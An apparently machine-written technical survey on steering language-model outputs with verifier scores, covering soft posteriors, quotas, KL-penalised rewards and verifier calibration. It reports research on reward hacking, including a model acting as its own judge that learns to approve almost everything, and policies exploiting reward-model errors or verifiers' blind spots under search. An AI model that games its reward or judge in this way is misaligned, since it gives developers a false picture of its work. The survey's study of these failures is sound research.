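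Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule to correct beliefs to fit a new state of affairs and Pearl's method to improve them with extra information, but concedes that this advice is vague. Pearl's method gives the same result whatever the order of updates, and evidence that is equally likely whatever the truth changes nothing. With Jeffrey's rule, an update that matches the existing prediction changes nothing, but the order of updates can matter. For example, setting politeness to 90% and then accuracy to 80% may move politeness away from 90%.

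The soft posterior is an application of Pearl's method of virtual evidence. The rater's approval is the evidence about which text the model wrote, and f(x) is its likelihood. As in Pearl's method, a verifier that gives every text the same score leaves the base distribution unchanged, and multiplying by two verifiers' scores gives the same result in either order.

A developer who instead applied Jeffrey's rule to the text would treat the scores as the groups' target shares. Rescaling 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to sum to 1 gives 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60. This method ignores the base shares, so the result would be the same even if 99% of the model's replies were curt. If the three groups had equal base shares, the soft posterior would give the same numbers and nobody would notice the mistake.

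Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, found the same pattern with physical measurements. In three experiments designed so that Jeffrey's rule was the right treatment, they compared it with virtual evidence and a newer method, distributional evidence. One experiment inferred a hidden quantity from an uncertain observation. When the prior (the distribution before the observation) was about as wide as the observation's uncertainty, the three methods gave very different answers. When the prior was ten times as wide, the answers were indistinguishable, because a wide prior has little influence to discard.

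In one of the other two experiments, a student estimates gravity from a single stopwatch reading of a ball's one-metre fall. Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence gave somewhat different estimates, but both comfortably covered the true value, while distributional evidence nearly excluded it. The other experiment used simulated observations of a planet crossing its star. The three methods agreed on every orbital estimate except the period, for which Jeffrey's rule gave a significantly different value from the other two. Misinterpreting uncertain evidence can therefore change the inference a great deal or hardly at all, and Munk and colleagues recommend working out the interpretation case by case.

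Machine-learning researchers use both Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence. Yu applied Jeffrey's rule to photographs whose annotators disagreed, treating the annotators' vote shares as given probabilities. On a set of 2,688 photographs with about 2.5 labels each, a network trained this way classified 71% correctly, compared with 64% for one trained on each photograph's most popular label. *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025) instead enters a neural classifier's predictions into a medical model as virtual evidence. It avoids the term "soft evidence" because other authors use it for both methods.

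### Quotas on the average score

A quota applies to the output as a whole. The developer requires an average score of m and, among all the distributions that achieve it, picks the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base distribution. The solution is:

q_λ(x) = p(x)exp(λf(x)) / Z

Here Z rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, and λ is whatever number makes the average score equal m. To see why this is the closest distribution, take any distribution c whose average score is m. For every text, log(c/p) = log(c/q_λ) + λf − log Z. Averaging over texts drawn from c turns the first two logarithms into KL divergences:

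KL(c, p) = KL(c, q_λ) + λm − log Z

The last two terms are the same for every candidate, and the first is zero only if c is q_λ.

In the example, a target average score of 0.7 requires a λ of about 3.2. The weights for curt, neutral and warm replies are then 1.4, 5.0 and 17.8, and their shares are 0.12, 0.26 and 0.62. A guidance exponent of 1.4 would also bring the average score to 0.7, with shares of 0.07, 0.37 and 0.56, but its KL divergence is 0.53, compared with 0.49 when using λ.

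The quota keeps more curt replies because its weights depend on differences between scores, while the soft posterior's depend on ratios. Raising a reply's score from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies its weight by 3.6 under the quota, and so does raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. Under the soft posterior, the same increases multiply the weight by 5 and 1.8. The soft posterior removes any text with a score of 0, but the quota still gives such a text weight exp(0) = 1, so a quota is a poor way to exclude something that must never appear.

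*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses "soft constraint" for a quota that sets a minimum average score. If the base distribution already meets the minimum, it stays the same. A minimum of 0.3 would leave the complaint replies as they are, since their average is 0.38.

With a yes-or-no verifier, a quota and Jeffrey's rule give the same result, because the exponential weight takes only two values. It changes the balance between passing and failing texts but not the relative probabilities within each group. With fractional scores, the two methods can differ greatly. A quota of 0.9 would leave only warm replies, while Jeffrey's rule with r = 0.9 makes 43% of the replies warm.

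Quotas for generated text go back to Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. Most methods at the time judged each output separately, so they couldn't express a requirement such as "half of these biographies should be about women". Khalifa and colleagues mostly used yes-or-no features but point out that a classifier's scores would also work.

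They first find λ by drawing a batch of texts from the base model, weighting each by exp(λf(x)), and adjusting λ until the weighted average of f(x) reaches the target. This defines the desired distribution but doesn't provide a way to sample from it, so they then train a second model to imitate it. During training, they draw texts from the best imitation so far and give more weight to those it produces too rarely.

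The base model in the main test was GPT-2 after further training on Wikipedia biographies, and 7.4% of its biographies were about women. Training toward a target of 50% raised this to about 36%. Another test set four targets at once, 40% each for science and art and 10% each for business and sports. Science rose from 1.5% to 20% and art from 10% to 32%, while business and sports ended at 10% and 12%. The formula for q_λ meets its targets exactly, so most of the shortfall must come from the imitation stage.

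*Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) presents two newer methods. Calibrating here means matching the output's statistics to a target, not making a verifier's probabilities accurate. CGM-reward estimates λ from base samples, as Khalifa and colleagues did, and uses λf(x) as a reward. CGM-relax does not estimate λ. It trains the model to minimise the squared distance from the target plus a small multiple of the KL divergence.

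They tested CGM-relax and CGM-reward on the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT, which they asked for children's stories about people in various professions. The target was equal numbers of men and women in each profession, but before training, only 18% of the model's stories about a lawyer had a female lawyer. CGM-relax left less than a third as much imbalance as Khalifa and colleagues' method, but moved the model further from the base model. CGM-reward left slightly less imbalance than the older method at the same distance from the base model. In six professions that the training hadn't covered, the balance improved in four and worsened in two.

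CGM-reward, which estimates λ in advance, usually failed in simulations with more than about 30 targets because no reweighting of the sampled outputs could meet them all at once. CGM-relax removed most of the error with up to 1,000 targets. Both methods work less well on rare outputs. When Smith and colleagues tried to halve the frequency of a class, the methods removed 80–90% of the error if the class made up 1% of outputs, but only about half if it made up 0.1%.

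### Rewards with a penalty

A KL penalty subtracts β from the reward for each unit of KL divergence, instead of setting a target. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* shows that the best distribution under this penalty is proportional to p(x)exp(r(x)/β). If the reward is the score f(x), this is the quota solution with λ = 1/β, so a β of 0.31 gives the same shares as a quota of 0.7. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula through statistical physics and control theory, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

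With log f(x) as the reward and β = 1, the guidance exponent is 1 and the optimum is the soft posterior. Conversely, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) start from the goal of sampling responses conditioned on being good and show, in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, that the reward must be the logarithm of the probability that a response is good.

Using f(x) as the reward, still with β = 1, hardly changes the shares of the complaint replies, which become 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. This reward differs even more from the soft posterior when all the scores are low. Suppose 90% of a model's attempts at a hard proof score 0.001 and 10% score 0.01. The soft posterior weights the better attempts ten times as heavily, which raises their share from 10% to 53%. With f(x) as the reward, the relative weight is exp(0.01)/exp(0.001), or 1.009, and their share rises only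 to 10.1%.

A smaller β doesn't solve this. To favor a text that scores 0.01 over one that scores 0.001 by a factor of ten, β must be about 0.004, but then a text that scores 0.9 gains a factor of about 10^44 over one that scores 0.5.

On the other hand, many verifiers can't reliably distinguish 0.001 from 0.01, and a reward that is very sensitive to the difference will amplify their errors. *RLPR* (2025) avoids multiplying probabilities for a similar reason. It rewards a model's reasoning according to the probabilities the model then assigns to the tokens of a reference answer. If these are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes their product five times as large, but their average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. The average also tracked answer quality better than the product did. So log f(x) is the right reward if the verifier's small probabilities can be trusted, and otherwise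 f(x) is safer.

Another common choice is z, the classifier's output before the sigmoid, but it exaggerates small differences between probabilities near 1. Wang and colleagues compare two responses with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 of being good, a difference a person would barely notice. With β = 1, the second response gains a factor of ten over the first if the reward is z, and a factor of 1.01 if the reward is the log-probability. In their experiments on making a small language model helpful and harmless, the log-probability reward gave better results across the range of penalties. Training on z did worse as the model moved far from its starting point, a sign that the model was exploiting errors in the reward.

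These formulas all give the optimal distribution, which training may not reach. Khalifa and colleagues trained a model with a KL-penalised reward for text that a classifier labels "very positive". Out of 10,000 samples, 4,418 were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism, and 3,560 were a single advertising line. The optimum of the penalised objective would have kept much more of the base model's variety.

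*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduces the problem in a setting small enough to measure it. The models choose each token based only on the previous one, the reward is 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest, and β is 0.02. After training, 99.6% of outputs were valid, but the models had collapsed onto a few of them. Matching hard conditioning would have required moving 70% of the probability. Other models of the same simple kind could reduce that figure to no more than 36%.

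*ARMOR* (2026) explains why the penalty doesn't prevent such a collapse. The penalty is an average over texts the model writes, so it penalizes texts the base model finds unlikely but not the loss of texts the base model would have written. *ARMOR* also treats a β of 1 as an extreme setting for a stress test. With log f(x) as the reward, a β of 0.02 would correspond to a guidance exponent of 50, so ordinary reinforcement learning is usually far from the soft posterior.

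### Graded rewards without a penalty

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded reward, with no penalty, to train models to follow instructions with several requirements. One language model turns each prompt into a checklist, and another then answers yes or no for each item. The reward is the fraction of items that get a yes. One example prompt requires an answer that consists of three bullet points, mentions Paris and avoids the word "travel". A response that meets only two of these requirements earns 2/3. This score is a degree of compliance, not a probability, since the response has certainly failed to follow the whole instruction.

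Dash and colleagues trained Cohere's language model Command R7B on prompts whose requirements a program can check, but did not use the program's results in the reward. On IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts of the same kind, the model's score rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with a judge of 20 billion parameters and to 85.0% with one of 120 billion. Training directly on the program's results gave 88.9%.

Using a checklist instead of a single verdict on the whole response raised the score from 80.8% to 84.2% with the smaller, weaker judge, but lowered it slightly, from 85.6% to 85.0%, with the larger one. The smaller judge recognised only 48% of correct responses when it assessed them whole, but 87% of the requirements they met when it checked each one separately. Better checklists also helped. After 200 training steps with the larger judge, the score was 81.0% with checklists from the untrained model,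 84.0% with those from a stronger model and 86.6% with the true requirements.

The model can also act as its own judge, but the reward then changes with the model. In a run without safeguards, the model learned to answer yes to almost everything, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. To counter this, Dash and colleagues took several votes on each item, trained the judge on labelled examples and on the model's recent responses, and penalised yes votes on responses that had failed. With these changes, the score reached 77.0% after 100 steps.

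These runs had no KL penalty, so training was not moving toward either p(x)f(x) or p(x)exp(λf(x)). With a fixed judge, average reward is highest when every response passes every item, so a response that scores 2/3 would eventually disappear. The partial credit helps training find complete responses, but it doesn't determine how common incomplete ones should be in the output.

### Which question each constraint answers

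A company that wants replies its customers would approve of can use the soft posterior. If its contract promises an average rating, it needs a quota. Jeffrey's rule suits someone assembling a test set in which a rater rejects exactly one reply in ten. The table gives the question each calculation answers and its result for the complaint replies.

| Constraint | Question | Curt | Neutral | Warm | Average score |
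|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft posterior | What does the model write when one random rater approves? | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Jeffrey's rule, r = 0.9 | What is the mix if 90% of replies had a rater's approval and 10% had a rejection? | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Virtual evidence, 9 to 1 | What is the mix if a clerk who gets one verdict in ten wrong reports approval? | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
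| Quota of 0.7 | What is the smallest change that brings the average score to 0.7? | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Reward f(x), β = 1 | How far should the model move if each unit of KL divergence costs one point of score? | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

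## Which kind of calibration the conditioning needs

The calculations so far assume the scores are accurate. Inaccurate scores can distort both the mix of texts the model produces and the developer's estimate of how many of those texts have the attribute. A calibrated verifier protects the estimate under certain conditions, but does much less to protect the mix.

### Calibrated scores that don't steer

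Suppose a verifier ignores the text and returns 0.38, the base rate of polite replies, for every reply to the complaint. It is calibrated, because 38% of the replies it scores 0.38 are polite. But weighting every reply by the same score leaves the base distribution unchanged.

A slightly better verifier might recognise curt replies but not distinguish neutral ones from warm ones. To be calibrated, it has to give both neutral and warm replies a score of 0.66, the fraction of the two groups together that is polite. Conditioning on its scores makes 59% of the output polite, compared with 64% for the original verifier, which separates all three groups.

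What distinguishes these verifiers is their Brier error, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. For a calibrated verifier, the Brier error is the average of f(1 − f), which equals μ minus the average of f². Dividing by μ gives 1 minus the average score under the soft posterior, so:

share of outputs that lack the attribute = Brier error / μ

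Dividing the original verifier's Brier error, 0.138, by 0.38 gives the 36% of impolite replies found earlier. The verifier that always returns 0.38 has an error of 0.236, so the same division gives 62% impolite replies. Between two calibrated verifiers for the same prompt, the one with the lower Brier error therefore steers better.

### Wrong scores that steer correctly

Halving every score gives 0.05, 0.25 and 0.45. This also halves each product p(x)f(x) and the base rate that divides them, so the soft posterior is still 0.13, 0.39 and 0.47. The verifier is now badly miscalibrated, since the average score of the output is 0.32 although 64% of it is polite. Acceptance sampling also takes 5.3 attempts per reply instead of 2.6. But the mix of replies is still exactly right, because it depends only on the ratios between scores. The scaling factor can differ from prompt to prompt, since the developer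 rescales each prompt's distribution separately.

Other ways of using the scores tolerate different errors. Adding 0.1 to every score does not affect a model trained with f(x) as a KL-penalised reward, because every exponential weight grows by the same factor. In the soft posterior, the same change reduces the advantage of a warm reply over a curt one from ninefold to fivefold. Best-of-N, which generates N texts and keeps the one with the highest score, tolerates any change that preserves the order of the scores.

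*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* uses only the order of the scores. Its algorithm sends the highest-scoring candidates to an exact verifier and generates more if they all fail. It assumes only that, within a prompt, a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. Under that assumption, its expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best policy that knows how scores relate to verdicts. This guarantee is loose, but in experiments the algorithm's cost was lower than that of the lowest-cost fixed policy with the same success rate, by a factor of 2.9 on competition mathematics and 5.5 on programming. The algorithm doesn't need calibrated scores because the exact verifier checks every answer before release, whereas a soft constraint has no such check.

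### Small scores and relative error

Ratios determine the soft posterior, so the verifier's error should be measured as relative error, the ratio of an estimated probability to the true one. In the hard-proof example from the discussion of rewards, 90% of attempts have a 0.001 chance of being valid and 10% have a 0.01 chance. Conditioning on accurate scores raises the share of the better attempts from 10% to 53%. If the verifier gives the better attempts a score of 0.001 instead of 0.01, all the scores are equal and the share stays at 10%. Then 0.19% of the proofs in the output are valid instead of 0.57%.

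The verifier was off by only 0.009. The same error near the top of the scale, 0.891 instead of 0.9, would change a text's weight by 1%. If every score is within a factor of k of the true probability, the soft posterior gives each text a probability within a factor of k² of the right one. One factor of k comes from the text's own score and the other from the base rate.

Expected calibration error can miss this kind of mistake because it averages the differences between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In the proof example, every attempt scores 0.001 and 0.19% of attempts are valid, so the expected calibration error is only 0.0009. A verifier that returned 0 for every attempt would also have a low error, 0.0019, but would leave the developer with nothing to sample.

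The problem also occurs in medicine. In *Fair admission risk prediction with proportional multicalibration*, La Cava, Lett and Wan (2023) point out that a model can meet a calibration standard for every group of patients and still have larger percentage errors in groups where the outcome is rarer. They propose limiting the percentage error instead.

Another option is to measure the gap between score and true rate by KL divergence, as *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration* (2025) does for sequences of forecasts. A score of 0.001 with a true rate of 0.01 gives a divergence of 0.014, while a score of 0.5 with a true rate of 0.509 gives only 0.00016. The squared difference is the same in both cases, so KL divergence is much more sensitive to errors at low scores. But the divergence also shrinks as events become rarer. A score of 0.00001 with a true rate of 0.0001 gives only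 0.00014, although it distorts the soft posterior by the same factor of ten as the first example.

For rare attributes it is therefore better to compare the true rate with the score as a ratio, but this takes a lot of labelled text. If the verifier gives a set of texts a score of 0.001, a developer would need to label about 300 of them, and find none with the attribute, to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.01, which is ten times the score.

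### Selecting by score within one prompt

For a single prompt, a calibrated classifier stays calibrated on the selected texts if the selection depends on a text only through its score. The average score of the selected texts then equals the share that have the attribute.

A selection rule that uses only the score multiplies the probability of every text that scores 0.5 by the same number. The relative probabilities of these texts don't change, so half of them still have the attribute. The fraction with the attribute also stays the same at every other score, and averaging over the scores gives the result. It holds for soft weights with any guidance exponent, for cut-offs and for rewards based on f(x).

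The argument for best-of-N needs one more step, because whether a text wins also depends on the other candidates, though only through their scores. Once the scores are known, the winner is a random text from those with the winning score, so its chance of having the attribute is still that score. With N = 4, the winner is curt 6% of the time, neutral 35% and warm 59%. The winners' average score is 0.71, and 71% of them are polite.

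A calibrated verifier avoids the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. Estimates are unbiased if options with the same true value get estimates that average to that value, and calibrated if options with the same estimate have true values that average to that estimate. Suppose every reply has a 0.5 chance of being polite, and an unbiased verifier returns 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. The highest-scoring of several replies will usually score 0.6 but still have a 0.5 chance of being polite. A calibrated verifier would return 0.5 for all of them. Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which amounts to calibrating them.

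Calibration also makes cut-offs easy to interpret. If scores are calibrated and a developer keeps only texts that score at least 0.9, at least 90% of those texts have the attribute. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) derive a version of this for factual accuracy in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*. They score each claim in a response by the probability that it is true if the earlier claims are true, then multiply the scores. If the scores were ideally calibrated, at most 10% of responses with a product of at least 0.9 would contain a false claim. Real scores are "far from calibrated in this sense", so they set the cut-off from data instead.

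Heavy selection also depends on a small part of the score range. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) write the expected quality of the best-of-N winner as a weighted average over the within-prompt calibration curve, which gives the true success rate at each score percentile. A larger N moves the weight towards the top, and at N = 64 about half is above the 99th percentile. They prove that quality can fall as N grows only if the curve turns down somewhere. A calibrated verifier's curve never turns down, because higher scores mean higher success rates.

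The effect of choosing the highest-scoring of N candidates depends on how the verifier's errors are distributed. If the score is the true quality plus independent normally distributed noise, a very high score is good evidence of high quality, and more candidates always help. If the noise occasionally produces extreme values, a very high score is more likely to come from the noise, and as N grows, quality eventually returns to the level of a random pick. It can fall below that level if the noise is largest for bad texts. In one simulation, the verifier ranked pairs correctly about 83% of the time and still failed at high N.

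Gui and colleagues produced a real case by hiding the question from a reward model. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and the reward model Tulu scored them. When Tulu saw only the answers, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256. The highest-scoring 1% of answers were correct less often than the average answer. When Tulu also saw the question, accuracy peaked at N = 64, with no statistically supported fall. Such failures were rare in their tests on public data, and all of them involved writing code.

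### What overconfidence does

An overconfident verifier returns scores too close to 0 or 1. A simple way to model this is to double the log-odds, log(f/(1 − f)), which for a classifier with a sigmoid means doubling z. Scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.012, 0.5 and 0.988. Under the soft posterior, curt, neutral and warm replies then make up 2%, 42% and 56% of the output. The average score is 0.76, so the developer would report that 76% of the output is polite, but the true figure is 72%.

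The calibrated verifier makes 64% of replies polite. The overconfident one makes more of them polite by steering harder, almost entirely against curt replies. It weights a neutral reply 41 times as heavily as a curt one, instead of 5 times, but a warm reply only 2 times as heavily as a neutral one, instead of 1.8 times. It also moves the output further from the base distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.66 instead of 0.34. A calibrated verifier with a guidance exponent of 1.75 would move the output about as far and make 74% of it polite.

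A check on unsteered text could mislead the developer about the direction of the error. Over the base distribution, the overconfident scores average 0.35, slightly below the true rate of 0.38, so the verifier would seem too strict. After conditioning, the average is 4 to 5 percentage points too high. This is because the verifier underrates curt replies and overrates warm ones, and conditioning removes most of the curt replies, so most of the remaining replies are overrated.

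The table compares the verifiers in this example.

| Verifier | Scores for curt, neutral, warm | Calibrated | Average score of output | Truly polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | Yes | 64% | 64% |
| Can't tell neutral from warm | 0.1, 0.66, 0.66 | Yes | 59% | 59% |
| Scores halved | 0.05, 0.25, 0.45 | No | 32% | 64% |
| Log-odds doubled | 0.01, 0.5, 0.99 | No | 76% | 72% |
| Log-odds halved | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | No | 51% | 52% |

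### Why pooled calibration can fail

Developers usually test calibration by pooling outputs from many prompts, grouping them by score and counting how many in each group have the attribute. They rarely test each prompt separately. A verifier can pass the pooled test and still give badly wrong probabilities once conditioning starts.

Suppose a service receives two prompts equally often. For prompt 1, 10% of the model's texts score 0.5 and the rest score 0, and none has the attribute. For prompt 2, every text scores 0.5, and 55% have the attribute. Of every 110 texts that score 0.5, 10 come from prompt 1 and 100 from prompt 2, and exactly half (55) have the attribute. None of the texts that score 0 has it, so the pooled scores are perfectly calibrated.

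Applying the soft posterior to each prompt leaves prompt 1 with only outputs from the 10% that scored 0.5, and doesn't change the outputs for prompt 2. All outputs score 0.5, but half of them now come from prompt 1, where no output has the attribute. The true rate is half of 55%, or 27.5%.

Rescaling each prompt separately causes the failure. If the service made one attempt per prompt and gave no answer when acceptance sampling rejected that attempt, it would answer prompt 1 only 5% of the time and prompt 2 half the time. One answer in eleven would then come from prompt 1, and 50% of the answers would have the attribute, as the scores imply. Retrying raises the share of answers that come from prompts like prompt 1, where the verifier was wrong about the few texts it scored highly.

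Scores may mean different things for different prompts because many reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) note in *Poolwise* that this training depends only on score differences within each prompt. Adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores leaves the training loss unchanged, so nothing in the training determines that constant.

In practice the constant carries some information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. Across six reward models, the average human helpfulness rating of the kept responses was 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's typical score before selecting lowered these averages by 0.07 to 0.33. It did not change the ranking of responses within any prompt, so a test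 of those rankings would not have shown the difference.

### Multicalibration

The guarantee for a single prompt extends to a whole service if the verifier has per-prompt calibration, meaning that its scores are calibrated within each prompt's outputs. Multicalibration is a more general requirement, which calls for calibration within every group the developer chooses, even if the groups overlap. If each prompt's outputs form one of the groups, multicalibration includes per-prompt calibration.

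*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration to protect groups of people from systematically wrong predictions. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies it to language models. It argues that ordinary calibration is too weak a guarantee when a model's performance varies so much between tasks, such as answering questions about US state capitals and providing citations for theorems in functional analysis.

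The usual method corrects an existing verifier one patch at a time. It finds the group and score where the score is furthest from the observed rate, counting common cases more heavily, and replaces the score with that rate, repeating until the remaining errors are small. Each patch lowers the Brier error, so fairness to groups doesn't reduce accuracy. In the two-prompt example, the first patch changes prompt 1's scores of 0.5 to 0, and the next changes prompt 2's scores to 0.55. Prompt 1 then has a base rate of 0 and no soft posterior, which is correct because the model never produces a text with the attribute for that prompt.

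The difficulty is that there are too many real prompts, and most appear only once. The standard definition also allows more error in smaller groups. In the version used in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026), a group's squared error can be as large as a constant α divided by the group's share of the data. With α = 0.001, a prompt that makes up 1% of the traffic can have a squared error of 0.1, so its scores can typically be off by about 0.3. For a prompt that makes up one in a million, the limit is 1,000, which guarantees nothing because the squared error between probabilities can't exceed 1.

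However, the soft posterior does not need full per-prompt calibration. Its weight is f(x)/μ, so two texts with the same score get the same weight if their prompts have the same base rate. The verifier therefore only has to be calibrated among prompts with similar average scores. A developer can find these groups without labels by sampling a few outputs for each prompt and averaging their scores. In the example, the averages are 0.05 and 0.5, so the two prompts fall into different groups. Correcting the scores within each group still requires labels. Best-of-N needs finer groups because its weights depend on the whole spread of a prompt's scores.

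*Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) has a more general theorem of this kind for covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the chance that a given input has the attribute doesn't. Conditioning a language model is one such shift. By the theorem, a multicalibrated predictor keeps its guarantee to the extent that the functions used in its calibration can approximate the ratio of the new distribution to the old one. For the soft posterior, that ratio is f(x)/μ.

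### Searching within a score level

Even perfect per-prompt calibration only guarantees that scores are right on average. Suppose 1,000 replies to a prompt score 0.9, of which 900 are polite and 100 are sarcastic. A method that chooses among them at random gets a polite reply 90% of the time. But if the sarcastic replies contain most of the exclamation marks, a method that happens to favour exclamation marks might choose mostly sarcastic replies. The average score would still be 0.9, and checking the classifier's calibration would not reveal the problem.

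Fedorova and colleagues found errors of this kind in a predictor of whether a language model's answers were correct, even though they had calibrated it separately for each topic. Among computer-security answers with confidence between 70% and 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% otherwise. A generation method that favoured this kind of reasoning could lower accuracy to 50% without lowering the average confidence.

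Adding reasoning-based groups to the calibration reduced the Brier error by 4.5% to 15.0% on four question-answering benchmarks. Finer groups leave fewer errors for a search to find. If each text is its own group, the only multicalibrated verifier is the one that returns every text's true probability. Fedorova and colleagues also avoid using the calibrated scores as a training reward, so that the model has no incentive to change its reasoning to suit the scores.

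A strong search can also find texts unlike any on which the verifier has been tested. Suppose the base model produces a certain kind of nonsense once in a million texts, and the verifier gives it 0.99. This error barely affects any measure of average calibration. The soft posterior can multiply the probability of a text by at most 1/μ, which is 2.6 in the complaint example, and best-of-N can multiply it by at most N, so both keep the nonsense rare. A search for the highest possible score has no such limit and may produce the nonsense every time.

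### Accurate predictions and unreliable gradients

Some methods follow a verifier's gradient as well as using its score. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest, and two texts with equal scores can have very different gradients. Ahmed and colleagues' method for controlling text, for example, runs the verifier on one sampled continuation and uses the gradient there to estimate the scores of similar texts.

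The theory is most developed for images. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. With classifier guidance, each step also follows the gradient of log f. This is the right correction for the soft posterior, since log q = log p + log f − log μ, and log μ is the same for every image. Halving every score still makes no difference, because it only subtracts a constant from log f. But the method now depends on the slope of f, which neither accuracy nor calibration measures.

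In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) show that a classifier with low prediction error can still have inaccurate gradients. Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability given to the correct label. The amount by which cross-entropy exceeds its lowest possible value is the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the classifier's. They prove that this divergence can shrink to zero while the error in the gradient stays constant or grows without limit.

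The proof multiplies the true probability by 1 + δ sin(nx), where x is one coordinate of the input. This changes the probability by a fraction of at most δ, but the factor's slope is about nδ. If δ is 1/n, the change in probability shrinks to zero as n grows and the error in the slope doesn't. In a simulation with 50 dimensions and δ equal to 1/n, raising n from 10 to 1,000 reduced the KL divergence from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the mean squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.34. With δ equal to 1/√n, the divergence fell from about 0.02 to 0.002 and the gradient error rose from about 4 to 300.

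Smoothness rules out such ripples. Sahu and colleagues show that if the classifier's slope and curvature obey limits similar to those of the true probabilities, a KL divergence of ε² ensures a squared gradient error of at most about dε, where d is the number of dimensions. They also prove that the dependence on ε can't be improved, so cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the bound on the squared error. The bound is also inversely proportional to the probability of the desired label, so it is weaker for rare attributes. Guidance exponents above 1 further weaken the guarantee for the final images.

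Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that typical deep networks may not meet all of these conditions. They tested the practical advice on images of handwritten digits, using two classifiers that differed only in whether their internal functions were smooth. The smooth classifier was 86.7% accurate and the other 86.1%, with almost identical cross-entropy. The smooth one had much smaller gradients, and when it guided generation, a separate classifier recognised more of the resulting digits as the intended ones.

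The positive theorem doesn't carry over directly to text, because it concerns continuous inputs and tokens are discrete. Gradient methods for text avoid this problem by differentiating with respect to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the verifier. But real texts occupy only isolated points in that space. A verifier could give every real text its true probability and still have any gradient at those points, so the warning about gradients applies even more strongly to text. A developer who steers by gradients needs to test the finished texts with human raters or a separate verifier, as Sahu and colleagues did with their digits.

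## How well calibrated real verifiers are, and what recalibration changes

Most verifiers that researchers measured in 2025 and 2026 give scores that are too extreme or too optimistic. Expected calibration errors of 0.1 to 0.3 are common, which means scores are typically off by 10 to 30 percentage points. Errors above 0.5 occur on hard mathematics. A simple correction often removes most of the error on similar text, but there is much less evidence that it improves what a language model writes.

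### Trained classifiers

Many of the published measurements concern guard models, which are classifiers trained to detect unsafe prompts and responses. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares eleven of them on seven held-out benchmarks, some of which contain responses written by language models. The average calibration error ranged from 0.09 for LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, to 0.26 for the smallest Granite Guardian. Larger models weren't reliably better calibrated. ShieldGemma's error was 0.12 with 9 billion parameters and 0.16 with 27 billion.

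The same comparison includes log loss (cross-entropy). A classifier that always output 0.5 would have a log loss of 0.69. Llama Guard 4 had a log loss of 1.69, although its calibration error of 0.13 was better than average for the group. It must therefore have given some correct labels a probability very close to 0. Under a soft constraint, a good text with such a score would almost never be generated.

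These figures measure the size of the errors but not their direction. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, cites an earlier audit that tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks and found the models overconfident. Hu also tested four guard models and found an average error of 0.13 on benchmarks with no documented overlap with the models' training data.

### Language models as judges

Hu also tested six general-purpose language models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on about 1,400 items from safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. Each model answered (A) to flag an item or (B) to leave it alone. Hu rescaled the probabilities of the two letters to sum to 1 and took the larger as the model's confidence. Each model also rated its confidence from 1 to 10.

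For all six models, confidence based on token probabilities was higher than accuracy, with calibration errors from 0.13 to 0.37. Stated confidence was better calibrated for every model, with errors from 0.04 to 0.19. But token probabilities better separated a model's mistakes from its correct answers. Stated confidence on a ten-point scale also can't distinguish a probability of 0.01 from 0.001, which a soft constraint may need to do. Sometimes developers can use only stated confidence. Hu had to do this for gpt-5.4-mini, a reasoning model, because OpenAI's interface hides its token probabilities.

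Llama-3.1-8B had the largest calibration error and flagged 85% of the benign items as harmful. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones, which gave an overall error of 0.37 on the balanced sample. On a service where only 5% of texts are harmful, its error would be about 0.7 if it behaved the same way.

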